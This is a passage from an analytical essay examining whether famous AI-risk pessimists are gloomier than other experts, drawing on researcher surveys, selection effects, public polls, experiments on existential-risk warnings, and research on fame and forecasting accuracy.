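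The field's median estimate doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the size of that jump mostly reflects respondents' preference for round numbers. Few people answer 7%, so the median moves from 5% to 10% once half of respondents give 10% or more. That share was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024 for the three versions of the question combined. The mean on the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

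A later poll provides only weak evidence. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from Romania's Playtech, describes a survey of 103 people who had written AI papers. The website Cybernews ran it in early October 2026, weeks after Coxon's resignation. In the survey, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected an extremely negative effect. These results do little to suggest that the field is panicking, but people who expect a good outcome may also see a 10% chance of a terrible one. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

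### Who answered the surveys

The response rates were 15% and 10%, so the people who ignored the invitation could hold quite different views. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues offered $50 for a survey with a median length of 16 minutes. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that recipients couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions about extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents said that they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a strong interest in the subject did not dominate the survey. Grace, who has led all four rounds, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

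The researchers also compared random samples of people who did and didn't respond. Those in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Eminent researchers are therefore underrepresented, which makes the survey less useful for judging whether they think differently. But Grace and colleagues also found that citation counts had no significant effect on how soon respondents expected machines to outperform people at everything. This only partly tests whether eminence goes with unusual views, because expecting such machines soon isn't the same as expecting them to be dangerous, and a heavily cited researcher may be unknown to the public.

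Another gap matters more for people like Amodei and Hubinger. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the companies building the most advanced systems, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. These staff may hold different views from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. If that pattern is general, Hubinger's estimate could be well above the field's but close to those of his colleagues. The 2023 survey gives some reason for doubt, because the median probability of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia, though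 its "industry" group includes many people who don't work on the most advanced systems.

One finding in the survey supports the complaint that the public picture is distorted. When Grace and colleagues asked whether people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Many researchers apparently think that the risk is real and that much of the worry about it comes from misunderstanding.

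### A gloomier field

Some of the famous pessimists are best compared with AI safety researchers, who are much gloomier than other AI researchers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%.

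No one in this group answered less than 5%, whereas a quarter of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey answered 1% or less. Hinton, Bengio and Ord alarm the general public, but their estimates would be among the lower ones at the summit. The highest answer was 95%, close to Yudkowsky's view. The question's wording again allowed for very different futures. One attendee put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but noted that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

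The organisers warned that the sample probably leans towards people who already thought the risks deserved their attention. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the summit invites people partly because they share an outlook, gives them memos by central members of the group to read, and then polls them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the survey measures opinion among people who chose to work on the problem and doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe.

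The answer can also depend on the risk. Ord's estimate for AI equals the median AI researcher's, but he was less worried about nuclear war than the specialists in the XPT were.

LEAP's panel would allow a comparison, at least for AI, that isn't confounded by differences in question wording or date. Twelve of its members appear on TIME magazine's lists of influential people in AI, and they answer the same questions at the same time as the other experts. With only twelve people, though, only a lopsided result would mean much. Even if fame had nothing to do with gloom, nine or more of the twelve would be gloomier than the panel's median about 7% of the time.

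### What the 2023 statement shows

People who argue that worry is widespread in the field often cite signatures rather than surveys. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 100 professors of AI. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree with it.

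The sentence contains no probability or deadline, which is why people with such different views could sign it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, both signed. In 2025, Buterin put the risk at 12% and Tegmark put it above 90%. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could also sign sincerely, since a 1% chance is an excellent reason to make reducing it a priority.

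The statement is good evidence that concern isn't confined to a few eccentrics, but it reveals little about how gloomy the signatories are and can't show what share of the field agrees. AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in a single year at the six venues it covered, and a hundred professors is a small group by comparison. Many of the others may never have heard of the statement before it came out, and the list of signatures doesn't record people who read it and disagreed.

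### Selection into speaking out

The people who speak publicly could be gloomier than their field even if fame doesn't attract exaggerators and journalists don't distort what experts tell them.

Imagine a field of 1,000 experts. Privately, 600 put the chance of extinction at 1%, 300 at 5% and 100 at 30%. More worried experts have more reason to speak publicly, so suppose that 2% of the first group speak out, 5% of the second and 20% of the third. That makes 12, 15 and 20 speakers, or 47 in all.

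| | Whole field | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 47 |
| Mean estimate | 5.1% | 14.6% |
| Median estimate | 1% | 5% |

Someone who follows the debate closely and gives every speaker equal weight would hear estimates with a mean almost three times the field's and a median five times the field's. All 47 gave their honest opinions, and the example doesn't show whose opinion is right. If the true risk were 30%, the public would be hearing disproportionately from the people who were right.

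The size of the distortion follows from a formula. If *p* is an expert's estimate and *s* is her chance of speaking out, then

speakers' mean = field's mean + Cov(*p*, *s*) / mean of *s*

where Cov(*p*, *s*) is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rise together. In the example the second term is 9.5 percentage points, which takes 5.1% to 14.6%. Doubling everyone's chance of speaking changes nothing, because the covariance and the mean of *s* both double. What matters is whether worried people speak more readily than their colleagues.

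The best-known voices may not be gloomier than their own fields. If the 600 sceptics in the example spoke publicly at the same 20% rate as the most worried group, 120 of them would join the other 35 speakers, and the speakers' mean would fall to 5.1%, the same as the field's. Some sceptics, such as LeCun and Ng, do speak out. If people at both extremes speak and those in the middle mostly don't, extreme views could be over-represented in the debate without biasing it on average.

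The example also shows how the views heard in public could become gloomier without anyone changing their mind. If one resignation makes it easier to speak, and the share of the most worried group who speak publicly doubles from 20% to 40%, the speakers' mean estimate rises from 14.6% to 19.2%. Something like this may have happened in September 2026. Portfolio presents the survey as evidence that the fear that month was not new and went well beyond a few loud insiders.

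Palisade Research, a non-profit, acknowledges this kind of selection in its recent series of filmed interviews about the risks of superintelligence. It interviewed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of the interviews by the time of SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade says the sample isn't representative because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

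Journalists then choose among the people who are willing to talk. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) featured nine experts, all warning of disaster. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* covered the same week's news but included both pessimists and critics. Among the critics, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that the predictions can't be proved or disproved, and Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University explained why making a pandemic virus is so hard. Two stories can't show which kind of coverage is more common. To test whether coverage favors pessimists, a study would have to compare the probabilities given by quoted experts with those given by experts whom nobody quoted, rather than just count how often each expert appears in the press.

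### Selection into the field

Selection also happens earlier, when people choose their careers. Suppose the 1,000 experts came from 15,500 graduates who could have entered the field. Of these, 12,000 would have put the risk at 1%, 3,000 at 5% and 500 at 30%, and these groups entered at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. This produces the 600, 300 and 100 experts in the example. Although no one's opinion changed, the mean rises from 2.7% among the graduates to 5.1% in the field and 14.6% among the speakers, because the more worried people were more likely to go on at each stage.

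Judging by the summit's figures, AI safety probably works like this. The direction is less clear for AI research as a whole. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Someone who expects AI to be very powerful might be unusually hopeful, unusually frightened or both. People who find the danger intolerable may also avoid AI companies, or leave them, as Coxon did. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. If a company's most frightened employees leave, the remaining staff will be calmer on average, regardless of how great the danger is.

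Audiences select themselves too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general question from the 2023 survey for people attending an event at Harvard. Before anyone spoke, their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The wording and answer format also differed, and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the study lists self-selection among the likely reasons for the gap.

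Studying the subject may have worried a field's members, so their gloom doesn't show that they are mistaken. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Thinking about the question may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Grace and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in a related question.

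### Pressures in the other direction

Everyone in the example reported their estimates honestly, but real experts have employers and reputations to consider. In a resignation post that had 24 million views when Zeteo reproduced it, Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, and it conflicts with what those people say publicly. People who sell AI systems would plausibly rather not be quoted on the chance that those systems will kill people. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

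Critics of the 2023 statement suspected the opposite motive, arguing that companies benefit when the public thinks their products are immensely powerful and that talk of extinction is a kind of advertising. Both incentives probably exist, and nobody has shown which is stronger. Listeners who know that a speaker works for an AI company therefore have reason to trust the speaker's number less, but they can't tell from that alone whether to adjust it up or down.

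Fear of ridicule more clearly pushes estimates down. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the page that hosts the 2023 sentence, says that experts can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to overcome this obstacle. The effect could be large. If the 20 most worried speakers in the example said 10% in public while believing 30%, the speakers' mean would fall from 14.6% to 6.1%, not far above the field's true mean of 5.1%. Selection and understatement would almost cancel out, giving the public a fairly accurate impression of the average expert's view. If fear of ridicule kept some worried experts silent altogether, the selection effect would also be weaker.

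The superforecasters, whose lower estimates are the benchmark for calling anyone gloomy, are also unrepresentative. They were chosen for accuracy, which is a better reason to listen to someone than a willingness to give interviews, but short-range tournaments tend to reward forecasters who expect little to change. If such people also give lower probabilities to unprecedented disasters, choosing the most accurate forecasters will lower the group's average estimate of extinction risk, just as choosing the most talkative experts raises the average estimate among experts.

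## Do prominent warnings change what the public believes?

Famous pessimists can distort the public's picture of existential risk only if people believe them. In September 2026, just after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, Politico polled 2,064 American adults on whether AI might destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% said it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took this to mean that most Americans believe the AI leaders' warnings, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) made a similar connection. But one poll can't show what the same people would have said a week earlier or without the warnings.

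### Is the public closer to the experts or the superforecasters?

Americans are gloomier about AI in general than the experts are. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compared 5,410 adults with 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences, using surveys from August to October 2024. In these surveys, 51% of the public was more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts.

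Much of the public's extra worry was about everyday life, and people can have such worries without having heard a famous researcher talk about extinction. More than half of the public (56%) but only a quarter of the experts were highly concerned about job losses, and 57% of the public and 37% of the experts were highly concerned that people would have less connection with each other.

LEAP's public sample allows a closer comparison. The first row below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's report on Wave 9, and the others come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the previous wave.

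| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Share who expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of reliably doing eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

The public is closer to the experts than to the superforecasters on all three questions, but only because the experts' answers fall between those of the other two groups. The public is the least hopeful of the three groups about AI's effect on the country, yet it also gives the lowest probability to a major disaster. These answers are compatible if people expect AI to advance fairly slowly, and to eliminate jobs and make life lonelier without killing large numbers of people.

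On extinction, the public's views seem much closer to the experts' than to the superforecasters'. The XPT's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, also closer to the experts' estimate. These results give some support to the idea that the public shares the experts' more pessimistic view, but only if the percentages are taken literally.

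### One in 20 or one in 15 million?

The organisers later asked people from the same sample the question in a different way. They first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Then they asked them to fill in the number in "1-in-X". The median estimate of extinction by 2100 fell from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million.

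The switch from percentages to odds or the examples could have caused this. The organisers changed both at once, so their data can't separate the two. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement attributed the change to the format. People usually see percentages between about 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and see odds in discussions of lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might write "1%" when asked for a percentage and "1 in a million" when asked for odds, and feel that she had given the same answer.

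Another commenter suspected that the examples influenced people's answers by showing them how small a probability can be and giving them numbers to copy. They probably had some influence, since the median answer of 1 in 15 million was very close to the example of a newborn's chance of becoming president. To find out how much, the organisers could randomly assign people to see either rare or common events and to answer in either percentages or odds, making four groups. The commenter suggested expressing the newborn's chance as 0.00001%, and replacing the rare events in the odds version with events such as rolling a five on a die. The examples would be responsible if answers were tiny whenever people saw rare events, and the format would be responsible if answers were tiny whenever people used odds. The two might also reinforce each other.

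The superforecasters gave their 1% as a percentage, so only the public's 5% is directly comparable with it. The public's other figure, 1 in 15 million, therefore doesn't prove that the public is less worried than the superforecasters. But if one group of people can give both answers, they probably don't hold a belief precise enough for either number to describe it.

People also overestimate small percentages on questions whose true answers are known. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, discusses a YouGov survey in which Americans' median guess was that 12% of people are transgender and 19% have household incomes above $500,000. The true figure for each was about 1%. If people answer questions about extinction in the same way, a stated 5% could reflect a belief that the risk is well below 1%.

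Even surveys that use percentages disagree. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier American study in which the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, compared with the college graduates' 2%. The most common answer in that study was only about 1%, so respondents seem alarmed or relaxed depending on whether one quotes the median or the mode. *Public opinion about existential risk*, an online study of 395 Americans, did match the college graduates' 5% for extinction from any cause, though over 100 years. This match doesn't rule out a bias from answering in percentages, since that would affect both studies.

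Verbal ratings don't solve the problem, because someone who called the risk "moderate" in the Politico poll might have meant 1% or 40%. Lists of possible causes have their own difficulty. In 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), for example, respondents' worries included alien invasion and infertility.

### Did the famous warnings leave a trace?

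The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of existential risks, asked Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century and counted how many mentioned AI, robots or computers unprompted. According to its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, conducted in early 2026 or earlier. The author calls the method rough but prefers it to asking for probabilities, because many people will give a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing AI as an existential danger.

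The best-known warning of the period, the one-sentence statement of May 2023, came between the second and third surveys. Awareness rose by only three points between them, which could easily be chance in samples of about 300. The later rise of nine points is too large to dismiss as chance, but it happened while AI was improving and spreading, and the survey didn't record who had heard any warning.

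Search data also show little response to the statement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the statement, the open letter calling for a pause and the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Polls over the same period found about 60% of people concerned about losing control of AI, with no clear upward trend. The warnings probably didn't cause a surge in public interest, though they may have persuaded some people who accepted the headlines without looking anything up.

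### What experiments have found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best causal evidence so far. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 paid online participants, mostly in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present-day harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't influence the results.

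The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, ratings in the third experiment rose by 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, but this rise was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Warnings in the news therefore seem to have a real but small effect on the people who read them.

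The question behind these ratings asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so the ratings measure neither fear nor the probability that the harm will happen. Someone could agree that AI is capable of destroying humanity while thinking that it almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question mixed different things, and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Their main text reports no effect of the existential headlines on the perceived likelihood of existential harm. It does report that people rated existential harm less likely than present-day harms or benefits.

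The only evidence on whether warnings change the probabilities people state comes from a Harvard event, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, co-author with Yudkowsky of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

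Most respondents (61%) didn't change their answer. The answer options in the middle of the scale were 20 points apart, so the average rise came from fairly large jumps by a minority. People who had previously heard a little about the subject moved up by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal moved up by 3. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. If newcomers generally respond most, each new warning should have less effect as the public becomes familiar with the argument.

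The study had no control group, its authors were the speaker and the moderator, and its audience was self-selected. Some listeners may have felt they were supposed to sound more worried afterwards. The audience was also unusually receptive and had a far longer exposure than a few headlines would give, so a typical warning probably moves a typical listener by less than six points.

Support for policy is a third outcome, and it may not change when the other two do. At the Harvard event, agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. This is support for a goal rather than for any particular law. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but they don't report results for either in their main text.

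Trippenbach and colleagues, campaigners seeking support for regulation, tested messages on 1,063 people. The theme of existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children performed best. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. However, their test was about mobilising people, and a message that fails to do that may still convince them that the danger is real.

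Many people also want regulation for other reasons. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies, so at least 13% supported standards without having that concern. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), which is based on the same poll, reports that over 90% consider guardrails important. The Existential Risk Observatory likewise found support for a government-imposed pause among people who hadn't named AI as an extinction risk.

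Warnings might also influence policy without changing public opinion. A meeting between Hinton and a minister, for example, may affect policy more than a million people reading about him. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people's tendency to treat AI as human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's evidence that existential headlines don't make individuals care less about present harms, but notes that the experiments don't show how such warnings affect funding or regulators' attention.

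### Other sources of worry

People imagined murderous machines long before Hinton started warning about AI. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, experts blamed films and science fiction for polarised views of AI, though this is their opinion rather than a measured effect. One interviewee said that the books of Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom contain wonderful stories, which make existential risk easy to talk about. Because some prominent experts persuade by telling stories, their influence is hard to separate from that of fiction. Fiction could also weaken their warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films leave audiences thinking of an AI takeover as a problem for superheroes.

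Personal experience is another possible explanation. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), about half of 5,023 adults said that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and forming meaningful relationships. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a mid-September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults in which more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, but people tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Those who expected job losses were more pessimistic about AI in other respects too. The job worries may have caused the wider pessimism, or a general distrust of AI may have caused both. Daily chatbot use could make AI seem harmless or make its power more obvious, and these polls can't show which happens more often.

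People also react to events. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with AI chatbots. These stories about identifiable people seem to have raised interest in regulation when warnings from famous scientists hadn't.

In 2026, news about AI's dangers came from several sources. In June the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and over the summer the warnings competed for attention with incidents involving AI systems. Incidents give insiders a reason to speak out, and their warnings lead to more coverage of the next incident. By September, someone who told a pollster that she was frightened might have been reacting to an incident, a researcher's comments on it, or both.

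LEAP's data suggest that nine months of news about AI had hardly changed the public's expectations before that. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the public's expectation of AI's importance by 2040 rose by only 0.07 on a ten-level scale, while the superforecasters' rose by 0.39. These ratings measure the expected size of AI's impact, not its danger.

### Isolating the effect of prominence

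None of the experiments varied how famous the speaker was. The headline experiments changed the subject of the news, and the Harvard audience heard one speaker make one case. A better experiment would give some participants the same warning, attributed at random to a famous researcher, an equally qualified unknown one or nobody. Other participants would read a reassuring message attributed in the same three ways, because LeCun's fame might lower risk estimates as much as Hinton's might raise them. The researchers would measure worry, estimated probability and policy support separately, ask for probabilities as both percentages and odds, and question everyone again some weeks later.

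A study testing whether the speaker's fame matters would have to be large. Suppose a warning moves people by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, as in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, and answers have a standard deviation of 1 point. If half of that effect came from the speaker's fame, the study would need about 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting fame's contribution. If only a quarter came from fame, it would need about 4,000 in each group.

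Even this would miss a large part of what fame does, because everyone in an experiment receives the message. Outside it,

change in the public's mean = share of people reached × average change among them

If a warning reaches 40% of adults and raises their estimates by six points, the public's mean rises by 2.4 points. A more famous but equally convincing speaker who reaches 80% would raise it by 4.8 points. An experiment in which each participant heard one of the two speakers would find them equally persuasive and miss this difference.

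Measuring a warning's reach requires a survey that is already running when the warning appears. If a pollster interviews a random sample every day, researchers can compare people who answered just before a sudden resignation or open letter with people who answered just after. The comparison isolates the warning's effect only if nothing else happens that week, which would have been a poor assumption in September 2026. LEAP could offer a partial substitute. Its public sample gave the 35% estimate for a major AI disaster before that month's warnings, so asking the same people again would show whether they have become more worried, but not whom or what they were reacting to.

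## Do experts in the public eye forecast worse than others?

People who distrust famous experts often cite a study that Philip Tetlock ran for about 20 years, before he discovered superforecasters, and described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes, and Tetlock scored their answers for calibration and discrimination. The commonly cited total of 82,361 predictions seems to count each outcome separately, since a third of it is about 27,500, close to the 29,000 predictions mentioned in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014).

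About 61% of the experts in Tetlock's study had given at least one interview to a major news outlet, and 21% had given more than ten. So most of the "famous" experts were people the media interviewed occasionally, and very few were as well known as Geoffrey Hinton is now.

### How strong was the link with fame?

Popular accounts of the result strongly link fame to poor forecasting. The science journalist Sharon Begley wrote that "the best predictor was fame" and that the most celebrated pundits were the least accurate. Fame was the only consistent predictor, according to a post from Marquette University Law School that relayed a newspaper column by Nicholas Kristof. Tetlock encouraged this reading in his Project Syndicate column *How Accurate Are Your Pet Pundits*, where he wrote that sceptics who suspect fame goes with worse accuracy in the long run are "closer to the truth".

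The correlations in Tetlock's book are more modest. He found that "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = .37) and less in the public eye (r = .28). Squaring these correlations shows that this style of thinking was associated with about 14% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in public prominence.

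Neither number is a correlation between fame and accuracy. If balanced thinking were the only thing connecting fame with overconfidence, the correlation between those two would be the product of the others:

0.37 × 0.28 ≈ 0.10

With a link that weak, the more famous of two randomly chosen experts would be the more overconfident about 53% of the time. The true correlation could be stronger, because fame and overconfidence may be connected in other ways. But a weak link fits the summary of the book in *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The post reports that education, experience and the other background factors had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. The strongest of these correlations was for fame, and the post calls it mild and negative. In a sample of 284, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

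Cognitive style predicted accuracy much better. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many things and distrust grand theories. Begley's article quotes him as saying that this distinction "did what none of the other traits did". On a measure that gave the average expert zero, foxes scored 0.015, random guessing scored −0.01 and hedgehogs scored −0.025. Even the foxes did much worse than the best statistical models, which scored 0.07. Fame is at best a rough sign that someone may be a hedgehog, so it's better to check how the person reasons.

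Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors largely cancelled out. Someone who listens to many overconfident experts in a public debate may therefore get a decent forecast, provided that the experts' errors don't all point the same way.

Foxes can also err by overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada and then divided the question into detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 across all experts and 2.09 among foxes. Writers on existential risk often describe detailed scenarios too, and foxes could believe too many of them because of the open-mindedness that usually helps them forecast.

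There is little other evidence on fame. LeCompte's *Does Accurate Forecasting Get Attention?* compared the accuracy of 60 stock market gurus with the number of Google results for their names and found a correlation of −0.05. With a sample that small, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2, so the result is compatible with both no effect and the mild one in Tetlock's data.

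Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, a group of students at Hamilton College, scored the predictions that prominent American columnists and politicians made from September 2007 to December 2008 in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* Economist Paul Krugman got 15 out of 17 right, while Republican politician Newt Gingrich got 13 out of 23. The study had no obscure experts for comparison, but its results show how much accuracy can vary among famous people.

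### Why do confident experts get attention?

Tetlock thought that overconfidence and media attention probably each contributed to the other. Overconfident experts may be more quotable, so journalists call them more often, and they may also be more eager to appear. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he imagined a producer choosing a guest who is sure that fundamentalists will soon stage a coup in Saudi Arabia over one who lists forces for and against and concludes that things will probably stay as they are.

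Attention might also make people more confident. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, reports research suggesting that a successful forecast can lead the forecaster to make bolder ones. The public plays a part too. Colvin (2006), in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, quotes Tetlock's description of experts, media and public as a "symbiotic triangle". If journalists mostly choose experts who are already overconfident, the overconfidence will predate the fame, but if fame itself makes experts worse, their forecasts should deteriorate afterwards. Tetlock's correlations can't separate these explanations, but a study that scored the same people before and after they became famous could.

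This favours pessimists only if bad news attracts more attention than good news, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. The effect is small and concerns headlines rather than the choice of experts, but it would still give an editor who learns from such data a reason to prefer the more pessimistic of two equally confident guests.

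Tetlock told WNYC that broadcasters like to pit a liberal hedgehog against a conservative one and let them argue. A programme on AI that did the same would give a confident sceptic as much airtime as a confident pessimist.

Contrarians get attention after a disaster as well. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines such as "He told us so", which The Guardian ran after the financial crisis. It also describes the aftermath of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, although the scientists won their appeal. Experts who expect such treatment have a strong incentive to issue warnings.

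That incentive is weaker for existential risk, since nobody would be left to prosecute an expert who had failed to warn of extinction.

### When being right is a bad sign

Some experts become famous because they predicted something that hardly anyone else did. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success can be evidence of poor judgement. Sensible forecasters rarely predict extreme events, because extreme events are rare. People who overreact to weak signals predict them often, so they are overrepresented among those who get one right.

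Suppose a market crashes in one year out of ten, and 100 people forecast each year whether it will. Eighty are careful, and each of them predicts 20% of the crashes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other years. The remaining 20 are rash and make each forecast by tossing a coin.

| | Careful | Rash | Share who are rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Expected to predict one given crash | 16 | 10 | 38% |
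| Expected to predict two given crashes | 3.2 | 5 | 61% |

Someone who has correctly predicted one crash is almost twice as likely to be rash as a forecaster picked at random, and someone who has correctly predicted two is probably rash. But careful forecasters are right in 91% of years, and rash ones in 50%. When a careful forecaster predicts a crash, it happens 69% of the time, compared with 10% for a rash one. Investors who counted only correct crash predictions would hire rash forecasters, but they would have little trouble telling the groups apart if they also counted false alarms.

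The conclusion depends on how many crashes the careful group can foresee. If it were 60% instead of 20%, 48 of them would predict a given crash, against 10 of the rash group, and success would be a good sign. The argument therefore applies best where even skilled people can foresee little.

Economic forecasting seems to be such a field. Denrell and Fang used the Wall Street Journal's surveys of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005, and called a forecast extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record overall, with an average error of 41.5% compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came top after correctly predicting high inflation. He based that prediction partly on a jeans maker telling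 him it couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

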